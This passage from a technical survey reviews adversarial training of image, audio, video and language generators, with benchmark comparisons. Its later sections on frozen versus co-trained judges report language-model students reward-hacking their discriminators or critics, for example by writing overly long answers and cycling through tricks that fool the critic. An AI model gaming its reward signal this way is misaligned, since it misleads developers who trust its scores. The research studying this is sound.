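Lin and colleagues tested the penalty on ImageNet at 256×256, training a small model for 20 epochs, twice per setting. Without the penalty, FID was between 172 and 178 for every strength of R1 and R2 they tried. With the penalty at its best setting, FID was 53.9. The penalty clearly stabilized this network, but the result is weaker support for the explanation, because the penalty also gives the generator a loss that doesn't change with the discriminator, and that could steady training by itself. R3GAN and GAT also train successfully without choosing a map, so leaving the map free doesn't rule out convergence, though it may make training harder.

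The penalty contains no real images, so the generator still has to learn what they look like from the discriminator. Lin and colleagues' largest standard model reached an FID of 3.98 with one pass per image. SiT, a flow-matching model with the same architecture and autoencoder, had an FID of 8.30 with 250 passes per image and far more training epochs. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the 2021 one, though each adversarial update takes more computation. Guidance reverses the order, improving SiT to 2.06 and the adversarial model to 2.38.

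The guidance behind the FID of 2.38 comes from a classifier separate from the discriminator. Lin and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, froze it, and added a loss that rewards the generator when the classifier assigns its images to the intended class. Classifier guidance alone lowered FID from 3.98 to 2.54. Discriminator augmentation, which distorts real and generated images before the discriminator scores them, lowered it only to 3.86 by itself. Using both lowered it to 2.38.

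### Interventions during training

Training these models still required manual adjustments. After 90 epochs, the largest standard model had an FID of 5.88. Lin and colleagues then lowered the learning rates and, after every epoch, replaced the generator's parameters with a running average of their recent values. By epoch 110, FID was 4.81. They reached 3.98 by lowering the rates again and, whenever progress stalled, reloading the discriminator from an earlier checkpoint, which they chose by testing a few by hand.

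Reloading an older, weaker discriminator counters the vanishing gradient that Arjovsky and Bottou described. Augmentation, which R3GAN and GAT also use, has a similar purpose because it makes real and generated images overlap more. Lin and colleagues state that their method does not solve the vanishing gradient problem. They found the reloading schedule by watching the runs, but they expect it could be automated. Two older remedies, separate learning rates for the two networks and an optimizer designed to damp circling, did not help.

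### One-step generators without a discriminator

Two methods from 2026 reach lower FIDs than any of these GANs. Like the GANs, they generate an image in one pass, but they train without a discriminator. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first, W-Flow, which compares whole batches of generated and real images from the same class and calculates the most efficient way to move one batch onto the other.

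Suppose two generated images have values 0 and 1 on a single feature, and two real images have values 0 and 10. If each generated image moved to the nearest real one, both would go to 0 and the real image at 10 would be ignored. An optimal transport plan has to use each real image equally, so it sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 10. W-Flow also matches the generated images with a second generated batch and subtracts that movement, which cancels the motion when the generated and real distributions already agree. The generator then trains with squared error to produce the shifted values. In a small model, reusing the first batch instead of drawing a second worsened FID from 7.08 to 17.57.

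The target also moves in W-Flow, because the plan changes whenever the generator does. But a fixed formula recalculates it from each batch, so no second network can lag behind the generator or become too good at rejecting its images. A moving target therefore does not make training adversarial, or necessarily unstable.

W-Flow does, however, depend on a learned measure of image distance. It compares images using the features of frozen masked autoencoders, which were trained to fill in missing parts of images. The training signal passes back through these encoders into the generator. The largest W-Flow model has an FID of 1.29.

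*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a lower score of 1.19 for Priming Models. The method first trains a network to recover images from a mixture of 20% image and 80% noise. It then gives the network pure noise and refines the output with a transport loss similar to W-Flow's, using the features of two frozen encoders. The first stage is essential. When the training inputs contained only noise, so that the network had nothing to recover, a small model ended with an FID of 65.08, compared with 1.65 at the standard mixture. Matching distributions from scratch can therefore be difficult even without a discriminator.

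Researchers tried to match distributions directly long before these methods, with little success on large datasets. *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent progress largely to measuring distances between the features of pretrained encoders, which capture the content of an image, instead of between pixels. The paper's own method is a borderline case. It trains small networks alongside the generator to estimate the mean and covariance of real and generated features for each label or prompt. These networks help evaluate the generator's output, but they are not adversarial, since each is trained only to estimate accurately.

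### Comparing the scores

All the scores in this table are for ImageNet at 256×256 with one pass per image.

| Generator | Co-trained discriminator | Frozen networks used in training | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Yes | VAE, DINOv2 | 2.18 |
| Adversarial flow, no guidance | Yes | VAE | 3.98 |
| Adversarial flow, guided | Yes | VAE, classifier | 2.38 |
| W-Flow | No | VAE, masked autoencoders | 1.29 |
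| Priming Models | No | Three feature networks | 1.19 |

The comparison favours the methods without a discriminator, but it does not isolate the discriminator's effect. According to Park and colleagues, the second-largest W-Flow model trained for 1,280 epochs, which took about three days on 64 H100 processors. GAT trained for 60 epochs, and its FID was still falling. Priming Models work directly on pixels, while the others work in the compressed space of the autoencoder, which limits the quality of their final images. W-Flow also builds guidance into training, while Priming Models do not use it.

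The encoders may also make FID too favourable. Park and colleagues rescored several models with the same code and averaged normalized distances over five feature networks, none of which was used to train the models compared. The diffusion model JiT, which runs its network 200 times per image, had a worse FID than W-Flow (1.88 against 1.33) but a better five-network average (8.69 against 11.07). Only the best Priming Model, with an average of 7.10, beat JiT on both measures. Another team lowered FID to 0.72 by training a generator directly on the distance that FID measures, but Park and colleagues left that result out of their ranking.

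A better comparison for GAT may be Improved MeanFlow, which learns from a flow objective and uses neither a discriminator nor an encoder-based loss. Park and colleagues report an FID of 1.74 for it, though it scored 3.85 in the benchmark of one-step models described earlier, which used its own settings. At best, a one-step generator trained without a discriminator or encoder-based loss can score better than GAT, but it needs much more training. No one has compared the two using equal computation.

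### How far adversarial training has been tamed

GANs trained from scratch can now produce good, varied images. R3GAN does this on small and medium-sized images with a discriminator alone, and GAT does it on larger ones with some help from frozen networks. Mode collapse looks much less inevitable than it did in 2021. Goldstein's prediction that GANs would remain extremely hard to train on diverse data looks too pessimistic for ImageNet.

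It is less clear that these GANs train reliably. Huang and colleagues tuned R3GAN's settings for their final results. They also report that training often fails if one removes the R1 penalty, adds normalization layers, or uses a higher learning rate with momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update over into the next. GAT's rule removes the need to tune the learning rate for each size, but Hyun and colleagues demonstrated it on only one dataset. Their longest run at 256×256 made 60 passes through ImageNet, while the full BigGAN collapsed after about 260. GAT may not need to train that long, since its images were already much better than BigGAN's after 60 passes, but the run was too short to rule out a late collapse.

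The adversarial flow models are further from meeting the standard of reliability, because people had to decide when to reload the discriminator. Lin and colleagues also report each model at the epoch where its FID was best, much as the BigGAN team took its scores from before training collapsed. A small ablation by Lin and colleagues gives some evidence of repeatability at the best setting, where the two runs differed little from their average of 53.9. With a stronger transport penalty, however, one pair of runs averaged 157 and varied by 62 in either direction.

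"Tamed" therefore fairly describes R3GAN on the datasets Huang and colleagues tested it on, but it only partly describes GANs on ImageNet at 256×256. A stronger claim would require training the same GAN many times on several large datasets, with settings fixed in advance and no intervention to save a failing run.

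## Adversarial losses inside current generators

R3GAN's generator learns only from its discriminator, but in many current image, audio and video generators the discriminator has a smaller role. It helps train the compressor that a diffusion model works with, or it is added late in training, after the generator has learned to denoise.

### The compressors under latent diffusion

Like GAT, a latent diffusion model generates compressed images, which the decoder of a frozen autoencoder turns into pixels. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loss for training this autoencoder. It combines a perceptual term, which compares features of the original image and its reconstruction, with an adversarial term from a discriminator that scores small patches. The discriminator reduces the blur that comes from training on reconstruction error alone.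 As in super-resolution, its task is fairly easy because the input determines most of the output.

These discriminators complicate the claim that researchers moved away from adversarial training, because many well-known diffusion systems have used one to train the decoder. SiT, the flow-matching model from the ImageNet comparison, uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was trained this way. But diffusion can produce good images without a discriminator at any stage. Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 model and JiT both do this by generating pixels directly, and JiT has a guided FID of 1.86.

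Compression still loses detail. When Lin, Zhang and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder of PixArt, a text-to-image model, the photographs lost about 37% of the power in their finest detail. In *PixRestore*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small transformer to repair damaged images, once on pixels and once in each of three compressed spaces. The pixel version had less than half the squared error of the best compressed one. This loss of detail has renewed interest in generating pixels directly, which also removes the need for the compressor's discriminator.

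### Why a single pass blurs

Late in training, discriminators mostly help a diffusion model generate in one or a few passes instead of dozens. To see why this is hard with squared error, suppose the data contain only the values −1 and 1, equally often. Training mixes a data value x_0 with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

At t = 1 the input is pure noise and contains no information about x_0. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0, which never occurs in the data. A one-pass generator trained to minimize squared error would output 0 every time, the equivalent of a blurred image.

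Using several passes avoids the problem. If the starting noise value is 0.8, the first pass predicts 0, and the program moves halfway there, to 0.4 at t = 0.5. An input of 0.4 is more likely to have come from 1 than from −1, so the second pass predicts 0.66. The program moves halfway again, to 0.53 at t = 0.25. The third pass predicts 1.00 to two decimal places, and the program ends there. Starting from −0.8 would lead to −1. Every prediction is still an average, but fewer outcomes remain possible as the noise falls.

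Developers often train a one-pass student to copy the endpoints of such a multi-pass teacher. Some blur remains in practice, even though each noise value now has only one correct output and averaging should no longer matter. With enough passes, the teacher maps 0.01 to 1 and −0.01 to −1, and a student that cannot change its output that sharply will produce values in between.

Going from noise to output in one pass is harder for video. In *One-Forcing*, Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how far the path from noise to video departs from a straight line in Wan2.1, an open video model. They found 92.5% of the curvature in the noisiest tenth of the path, where a one-pass student has to make its only prediction. They then straightened the path while keeping its endpoints. After 300 training steps, a four-pass student trained on the straightened path scored 71.1 on VBench, a benchmark of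 video quality and prompt matching, compared with 61.2 for a student trained on the original path.

As in super-resolution, a discriminator can remove the blur by giving low scores to the values in between. But here, always outputting 1 would be mode collapse, so the discriminator brings back that risk.

Adversarial distillation of this kind produced Stable Diffusion Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. Adversarial Post-Training (Shanchuan Lin and others, 2025) extended the approach to text-to-video. It trains an existing diffusion model against a discriminator until the model can generate a video in one pass. Feng and colleagues describe a follow-up that generates one compressed frame per pass for real-time streaming.

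### Stable Audio 3 step by step

*Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker et al., 2026) describes in detail a system that uses discriminators twice. Its models generate music and sound effects from text, and the two larger ones can produce over six minutes of audio in under two seconds on an H200 GPU.

The first discriminator helps train the autoencoder, which turns each second of stereo sound into about 11 lists of 256 numbers, 32 times fewer numbers than in the original. The autoencoder's loss combines a comparison of the original and reconstructed spectra, a relativistic adversarial loss, and several terms that organise the compressed space. The autoencoder then stays frozen while the generator trains in three stages.

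In the first stage, the generator learns by flow matching, in which it receives a noisy recording and predicts the difference between the noise and the clean sound, with squared error as the loss. This base model works well but used 50 passes per recording in the team's tests.

The second stage is a warm-up of 10,000 training steps. A frozen copy of the base model acts as the teacher and traces a path from noise to finished sound in 15 sampling steps. The student starts from a random point on that path and learns to predict the finished sound in one pass. The loss is again squared error, and the output lacks fine detail.

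The third stage drops the teacher and the squared error. The student makes a one-pass prediction from a noisy recording, and a discriminator compares it with a real recording that has the same prompt. Because the target is real data, the student can outperform its teacher.

The discriminator starts from the base model's parameters, so it already extracts useful features from noisy audio. A small added network turns the discriminator's 14th-layer features into scores. Before the discriminator processes the real and generated recordings, the training program adds identical noise to them at a randomly chosen level. The discriminator can compare only their overall structure when the noise is high, but can also compare details when it is low.

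Two more losses help the output match the prompt. The discriminator also learns to distinguish a recording paired with its own prompt from one paired with another recording's prompt, which stops it from relying on sound quality alone. The generator has a loss from CLAP, a frozen model that measures how well a sound matches a text. Evans and colleagues credit CLAP with preventing mode collapse.

The table gives the Fréchet Audio Distance, the audio counterpart of FID, for two minutes of music (lower is better).

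| Model | Base model, 50 passes | Post-trained, 1 pass | Post-trained, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.162 | 0.439 | 0.145 |
| Medium | 0.143 | 0.258 | 0.107 |
| Large | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.101 |

One pass is still much worse than 50, even with the discriminator, and the released settings use eight. Between passes, the program adds fresh noise, less each time, and the model predicts the clean sound again, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. With eight passes, the large model takes 0.81 seconds instead of 3.90 and scores slightly better than it did before post-training.

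The table cannot show how much of the gain comes from the discriminator, because it compares models before the warm-up with models after both later stages. The distance also uses features from a CLAP network similar to, but not the same as, the one used in training, so the score may favour the post-trained models. In a listening test, 14 people compared the finished models with other systems but not with the 50-pass base models.

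### Distribution matching distillation

Some one-step generators learn from a second network that updates throughout training but does not oppose them. Distribution matching distillation compares the slopes of two log-densities at each generated sample x:

∇ log p_gen(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)

The generator then moves its samples in the opposite direction. Suppose the data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the generator's samples follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 2.5, the generator's slope is −0.5 and the data's slope is −2.5. The difference is 2, so the sample moves left, towards the data. When the two curves coincide, the difference is zero everywhere.

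A diffusion model can estimate these slopes for noisy samples because its noise prediction points away from regions of high density. A frozen teacher estimates the slope for the data, and a second diffusion model, called the fake-score network, estimates it for the generator's output. The generator's distribution changes during training, so the fake-score network keeps training on the generator's latest output.

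The fake-score network is trained alongside the generator, and its output helps train the generator. Unlike a discriminator, it is trained with ordinary denoising error on generated samples, and telling them from real ones doesn't reduce its loss. Its target changes only when the generator does, so it can still lag behind, but the two networks don't have opposing objectives.

The signal is still close to a GAN's, because an ideal discriminator's raw output is log(p_data/p_gen), and the gradient of that output is the same difference with the sign reversed. Distillation changes how the networks learn the signal. It also lowers KL(p_gen ‖ p_data), a divergence that penalizes a generator only slightly for leaving out a mode.

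One-Forcing adds a discriminator to this method because Feng and colleagues found that distribution matching alone gave blurry one-pass videos. They attached a small discriminator to the fake-score network, so that one network both tracks the generator's distribution and compares its videos with real ones. In an ablation, the discriminator raised the VBench score from 75.3 to 80.4. The best version scored 83.8 with one pass per compressed frame, close to the 84.3 that the similarly sized Wan2.1 model scored with 50 denoising steps.

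Training stability depended on how much video the generator produced at once. Training was stable without gradient penalties and took 200 iterations when the generator produced one compressed frame at a time, but it needed the R1 and R2 penalties and took 750 iterations when the generator produced three. Feng and colleagues suspect that shorter blocks make it easier to attribute the discriminator's score for a whole video to individual predictions.

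### Continuous Adversarial Flow Models

Discriminators can also improve a diffusion model that keeps its full number of passes. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the team that developed the adversarial flow models described earlier, addresses a weakness of squared error. Squared error penalizes an error that leaves an image realistic as much as an equally large one that spoils it. This matters because a real network can't fit its targets perfectly, and the loss determines which errors remain. A frozen feature network could measure realism better, but the team warns that a generator can exploit a fixed measure, so they train a discriminator along with the generator.

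The discriminator assigns a number D to every noisy image and time. The generator predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which the image should change, and the score for that velocity is the rate at which D changes along it:

s(v) = ∇D · v + ∂D/∂t

The discriminator minimizes (s(v_real) − 1)² + (s(v_gen) + 1)², and the generator minimizes (s(v_gen) − 1)². In one dimension, suppose D rises by 0.5 per unit and stays constant over time. A real velocity of 1 then scores 0.5, and a generated velocity of −1 scores −0.5. The generator's loss is 2.25 and would fall to zero as the generated velocity rose to 2. That is twice the correct value, so the generator would overshoot if this discriminator stayed frozen.

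In the ImageNet experiments, the discriminator started as a copy of the pretrained generator, with small changes. For SiT, the discriminator trained alone for two epochs, then received 16 updates for each generator update. Ten epochs of this adversarial post-training lowered SiT's FID without guidance from 8.26 to 3.63. In a control run, ten epochs of ordinary flow matching instead gave an FID of 8.64, so extra training does not explain the gain. JiT's FID improved from 7.17 to 3.57, while its control worsened to 9.30.

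If the two warm-up epochs are part of the ten, SiT's generator needed only about 2,400 updates, compared with about 50,000 in ten epochs of flow matching. Lin and colleagues count images seen by either network toward the epoch total and use batches of 256 for SiT. The eight epochs after warm-up therefore contain about 40,000 batches, of which the generator used one in 17.

The gain from the adversarial stage looks smaller when compared with guidance, since SiT already had an FID of 3.65 with mild guidance. FID alone is also not enough to tell whether the adversarial stage reduces variety, as guidance does. But the stage does more than replace guidance, because SiT's best guided FID also improved, from 2.06 to 1.53, though JiT's barely changed, from 1.86 to 1.80.

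The method also worked on Z-Image, a text-to-image model. After 20,000 iterations, the model scored 0.85 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions. The control, with the same number of flow-matching iterations, scored 0.81. Lin and colleagues had to lower the discriminator's learning rate to avoid sudden jumps in its loss.

### Matched controls in pixel diffusion

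Lin, Zhang and colleagues kept the original diffusion loss and added an adversarial loss with a small weight. They applied the adversarial loss only at lower noise levels, where the overall layout of the image is already settled. The models they tested included DeCo and PixelGen, which generate pixels, and SANA and PixArt, which generate compressed images. For each model they trained a control from the same checkpoint, with the same data and number of steps but no discriminator.

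| Model | What the discriminator uses | FID, control → adversarial | Recall, control → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo | Frozen DINOv2 features and the prompt | 33.27 → 28.59 | 0.361 → 0.406 |
| PixelGen | Frozen DINOv2 features | 33.94 → 33.20 | 0.319 → 0.403 |
| SANA | Compressed image | 36.58 → 36.24 | 0.340 → 0.325 |
| SANA | Patches of the decoded image | 36.58 → 40.95 | 0.340 → 0.219 |
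| PixArt | Compressed image | 33.70 → 35.08 | 0.433 → 0.425 |
| PixArt | Frozen DINOv2 features of the decoded image | 33.70 → 34.25 | 0.433 → 0.188 |

The discriminator improved both quality and variety in the two pixel models. The PixelGen gains are harder to attribute to the discriminator, because the adversarial loss replaced a perceptual loss that the control kept.

The DeCo gain came largely from fine detail. In photographs, power falls as detail gets finer, roughly as 1/f^α, where f is the spatial frequency. The measured α was about 2.19 for real images, 2.59 for the control and 2.24 with the discriminator. Each doubling of frequency thus cuts power by a factor of 4.6 for real images, 6.0 for the control and 4.7 with the discriminator. A simple sharpening filter could match this spectrum but lowered FID only to 32.3. The generated images were also no closer to the training images than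 before, which is evidence against memorization.

All these measures are automatic, and some may not reflect quality well. On TOPIQ, which scores single images without a reference, real photographs scored 0.57, lower than both the control (0.71) and the adversarial model (0.77). Increasing the weight of the adversarial loss kept raising this score, but at high weights the model did worse than the control on one measure of distance from real images.

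Adding adversarial training to a finished model can reduce recall, which fell by more than half in one PixArt run and by about a third in one SANA run. Lin, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of gains in these models to the frozen decoder. In their tests, the same small change produced 3.5 to 11 times less fine detail when passed through PixArt's decoder than when applied directly to pixels. This can't be a general limit on models that generate compressed images, because SiT is one and improved greatly under the continuous adversarial method. The two studies differ in loss, data and number of discriminator updates, so it is unclear which difference matters.

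### Why a late adversarial stage is often stable

A generator that has already learned to denoise starts closer to the data, where the convergence proofs apply best. Lin and colleagues' continuous adversarial method gives a partial test of this explanation, because they also used it to train a small SiT model from scratch. Training worked, but over 1,000 epochs it progressed more slowly than flow matching, and the team adjusted the settings along the way. In their case, pretraining mainly made adversarial training efficient. Starting near the data is also not enough by itself. One-Forcing still needs gradient penalties with longer blocks, and on DeCo, training collapsed when the generator learning rate was ten times higher.

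Pretrained features in the discriminator seem to matter more for what the generator learns than for whether training stays stable. On DeCo, discriminators built on frozen pretrained networks lowered FID from the control's 33.27 to between 28.6 and 31.0. Discriminators that learned their own features from scratch left FID between 32.5 and 33.5, but those runs did not collapse. *ImageRAGTurbo* (Qiu, Ramshankar et al., 2026) fine-tuned a few-step image generator against a discriminator with a frozen pretrained encoder, and still used spectral normalization to keep training stable.

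A stronger feature network could even make training worse, because a discriminator that separates real from generated samples too well gives a vanishing gradient. Stable Audio 3, One-Forcing and ImageRAGTurbo all add noise to both kinds of sample before the discriminator scores them. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed this remedy, and it may contribute as much to stability as pretraining does, although none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

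Short training leaves less time for a collapse. One-Forcing needed 200 iterations and SiT about 2,400 generator updates, whereas BigGAN collapsed after 165,000. DeCo took only 30,000 steps, but with batches of 512 and about 60,000 images, it made about 256 passes through the data, nearly as many as BigGAN made before it collapsed. DeCo also kept its diffusion loss, whose fixed target probably steadied the generator. SiT had no such loss during its much shorter adversarial stage.

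### Failed runs and published systems

The use of discriminators in released models shows that experienced teams can make them work and find them worth the extra computation. We can't tell from these models how often discriminators fail, since teams seldom publish failed runs. The published learning rates, noise levels and update ratios are also the ones that worked after a search, and they may work only within a narrow range, as the DeCo collapse suggests.

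Repeated success with one recipe is better evidence than a single good model. Evans and colleagues used the same three stages for four models, which ranged from 459 million to 2.7 billion parameters and covered both music and sound effects. They do not report how many runs each model took. Lin, Zhang and colleagues also provide useful evidence by publishing their PixArt and SANA runs, in which the discriminator mostly failed to help.

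## Experiments that freeze or update the judge during training

Training against a judge can run smoothly and still fail if the generator finds outputs that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. The continuous adversarial method trains its discriminator along with the generator instead of relying on a fixed measure of realism, and the risk of reward hacking is a stated reason for this choice.

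Freezing the judge gives the generator a stationary target, as diffusion does. In diffusion, however, the training program makes every noisy input from a real image, so the generator has no influence over which inputs the loss is computed on. A frozen judge scores the generator's own output, so the generator can drift towards outputs unlike any that the judge learned from, where a high score may be meaningless. Updating the judge on the newest output should prevent this, but it makes the target move again.

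### Generative Adversarial Distillation

The most direct comparison of a frozen and a co-trained judge comes from language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains small open models, the students, to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model whose answers anyone can collect but whose internal probabilities are hidden. The usual method fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers with next-token prediction. The paper's method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), adds a discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns the final token's activations into one score. The discriminator trains on the relativistic loss from R3GAN, with the teacher's answer in place of the real image and the student's in place of the generated one.

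The student's reward is the discriminator's score for its answer. The student learns from this score through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to the REINFORCE updates of early language GANs. The student writes eight answers to each prompt. The training program calculates how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

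Ye and colleagues collected answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. In a warm-up pass, the student learned from the teacher's answers by next-token prediction while the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial passes followed. The table gives scores on 500 held-out prompts, where 50 means the grader, GPT-4o, rated the answers as highly as its own.

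| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7. In almost every comparison, human raters also preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the pairs and the alternative in fewer than 30%.

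Ye and colleagues tested whether updating the discriminator mattered by training a student against a frozen one. They gave the student the usual fine-tuning, froze it, and trained a discriminator for two passes to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher averages about 330 on the test prompts. Answers did not grow like this with the co-trained discriminator. The paper describes the co-trained run as stable for thousands of steps, but the whole run lasted about 2,400 steps, of which only about 1,600 were adversarial.

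The difference between the two runs is large and appears early, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison tracks only answer length as a sign of exploitation, and a student could exploit a judge without changing the length of its answers. GAD's students also became somewhat wordier. The 14B student averaged 439 tokens on the test prompts, up from 322 before training. This may have helped its scores, since the grading instructions count level of detail as a merit. Ye and colleagues also considered only saved copies of each model with an acceptable answer length and picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score, so the table would not show a length problem that developed later.

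Like image GANs, GAD needed a balance between its two networks, the student and the discriminator. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below its score with fine-tuning alone. Giving the 3B student a 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### Why even an accurate judge fails when frozen

The frozen discriminator may have been accurate and still exploitable. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal score is log(p_teacher / p_student) plus a constant for each prompt, the counterpart of the log-ratio for an ideal image discriminator. The ratio is specific to the student whose answers the discriminator was trained on, so it is out of date as soon as the student changes.

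The bell curves from the section on theory illustrate this. Suppose the data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the generator's output follows one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal score is then ½ − x, which rises as x falls. At first this moves the generator in the right direction, but a generator that only maximizes this score will move past 0 and keep going. With a co-trained discriminator, the ideal score would become ½ + x once the generator's curve had moved to −1, and this would push the generator back to the right.

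Developers often limit such drift with a penalty on the KL divergence between the generator and its starting point. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give the standard formula for the best generator under a frozen score r and a penalty of strength β:

p(x) = p_start(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, this is a bell curve centred on 1 − 1/β. A strength of 1 puts it at 0, exactly on the data. A strength of 0.5 puts it at −1, as far from the data as it began but on the other side.

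In principle, a frozen discriminator can be enough if it is ideal and the penalty has the right strength. Real discriminators are not ideal, and developers often use weak penalties so that the generator can change. Ye and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which would put the curve in the example at −999, although the number does not carry over directly because GRPO rescales the scores. They did not try a stronger penalty with the frozen discriminator, so their experiment does not show that updating it was the only way to prevent the runaway answers.

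### Forgotten failures in GAD

Ma and colleagues at Meta found a weakness in GAD's updates. At every step, GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student makes up facts for a while and then switches to unhelpful refusals, the discriminator sees almost no new examples of invented facts, and further updates may make it stop giving them low scores. The student can then go back to inventing facts. The generator in Goodfellow's toy experiment moved from cluster to cluster in a similar way.

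Their remedy is to keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's answer. They draw half of every discriminator batch from this pool. The student still trains only on fresh answers, so old answers affect it only through the discriminator's scores.

A small example from the paper shows how the pool steadies the scores. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal discriminator then scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If the student's recent answers were evenly split between A and B, mixing them in equal parts with its current answers gives a pool that is 35% A, and the gap drops to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on the latest batch.

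The pool also makes the discriminator slower to detect when the student has matched the teacher. If the student in this example reached the teacher's 80% while the pool was still evenly split, the gap would be 0.77 instead of zero, and the student would overshoot. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the scores more accurate only if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. Their pool covers only the last 16 steps or so, which keeps this bias small but leaves the discriminator without older samples.

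The team trained a Qwen and a Llama student with both methods, three times each, and had three language models grade their answers on four sets of prompts. The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the grader, and helped in all 24 combinations of student, grader and prompt set. These 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers. GAD's lead over plain fine-tuning depended heavily on the grader, averaging between 0.1 and 1.9 points with the Qwen student.

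Ma and colleagues also tested the discriminator on fresh answers before each of 748 updates. In one run of each method, its accuracy fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it. Each time, the discriminator scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not, so the student had briefly found a way to fool it. The team did not measure whether these episodes made the answers worse. Average accuracy was about 90% with either method, so the discriminator could usually tell the student's answers from the teacher's, even though graders gave them similar marks.

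### Critics near expert level

Cai and colleagues taught language models to reason by training a judge alongside them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually relies on a verifier, a program that checks the final answer, but many tasks have good example answers and no such program. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both generator and critic. The generator reasons about a question and answers it. The critic receives an expert's answer and a generated one, reasons about both, and decides which is the expert's. The critic gets a reward when it is right, and the generator gets one when the critic is wrong.

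The team first considered a critic that labels one answer at a time as expert or generated. Such a critic becomes uninformative as the generator improves, and if the generated answers are as good as the expert's, its labels are random. Of 16 answers to a question, about eight then receive a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely for no reason. An image discriminator in the same position outputs ½ everywhere, which has no slope, so the generator doesn't change. The critic has to choose one label or the other, so its rewards push the generator in random directions.

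Comparing two answers side by side helps because the expert's answer gives the critic a standard. But the critic would still have to guess between two equally good answers, so Cai and colleagues let it declare a tie. On mathematics, the rewards were as follows:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
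| Picks the generated answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is 70% sure which answer is the expert's has an expected reward of 0.7 for choosing it, compared with 0.55 for declaring a tie. It therefore does best to choose only when it is more than 55% sure. If it declares a tie for all 16 answers, the generator gets a reward of 0.6 for each. No answer scores above the group's average, so the generator doesn't change.

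The team removed one component at a time from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on 635 mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for critic and generator | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
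| No store of earlier answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point difference for the tie option could be chance. The store of earlier answers made the largest difference. It held all the generator's past answers, going back much further than the pool that Ma and colleagues used, and supplied half of the critic's comparisons. Without it, the generator cycled through tricks that fooled the critic. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, which ended learning. A judge updated only on the latest output can therefore still be open to exploitation.

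Mathematics allows a better test of exploitation than answer length, because a verifier can measure true accuracy without taking part in the training. The generator's accuracy improved, which would not have happened if it had only learned to fool the critic. With 7 billion parameters, RARO reached 57.5% on DeepMath, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a verifier and 66.2% for training with one. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a smaller model reached 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training with a verifier.

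The critic still missed many errors. After about 150 steps, it declared a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons. If the generator was right about 41% of the time in training, as it was on the test problems, then in at least about 29% of comparisons the critic declared a tie when the generated answer was wrong. A small model often cannot tell whether a hard problem has been solved, and updating it on more answers does not necessarily teach it to do so.

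Training was less steady on poetry, where the examples were published poems and the grader was GPT-5. Both roles' rewards and the quality scores oscillated, though the scores rose overall. The largest model's poems beat the published ones in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning alone. No verifier exists for poems, so these figures cannot rule out that the generator learned to write poems that score better with language models than with human readers.

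### Adversarial rewards for images

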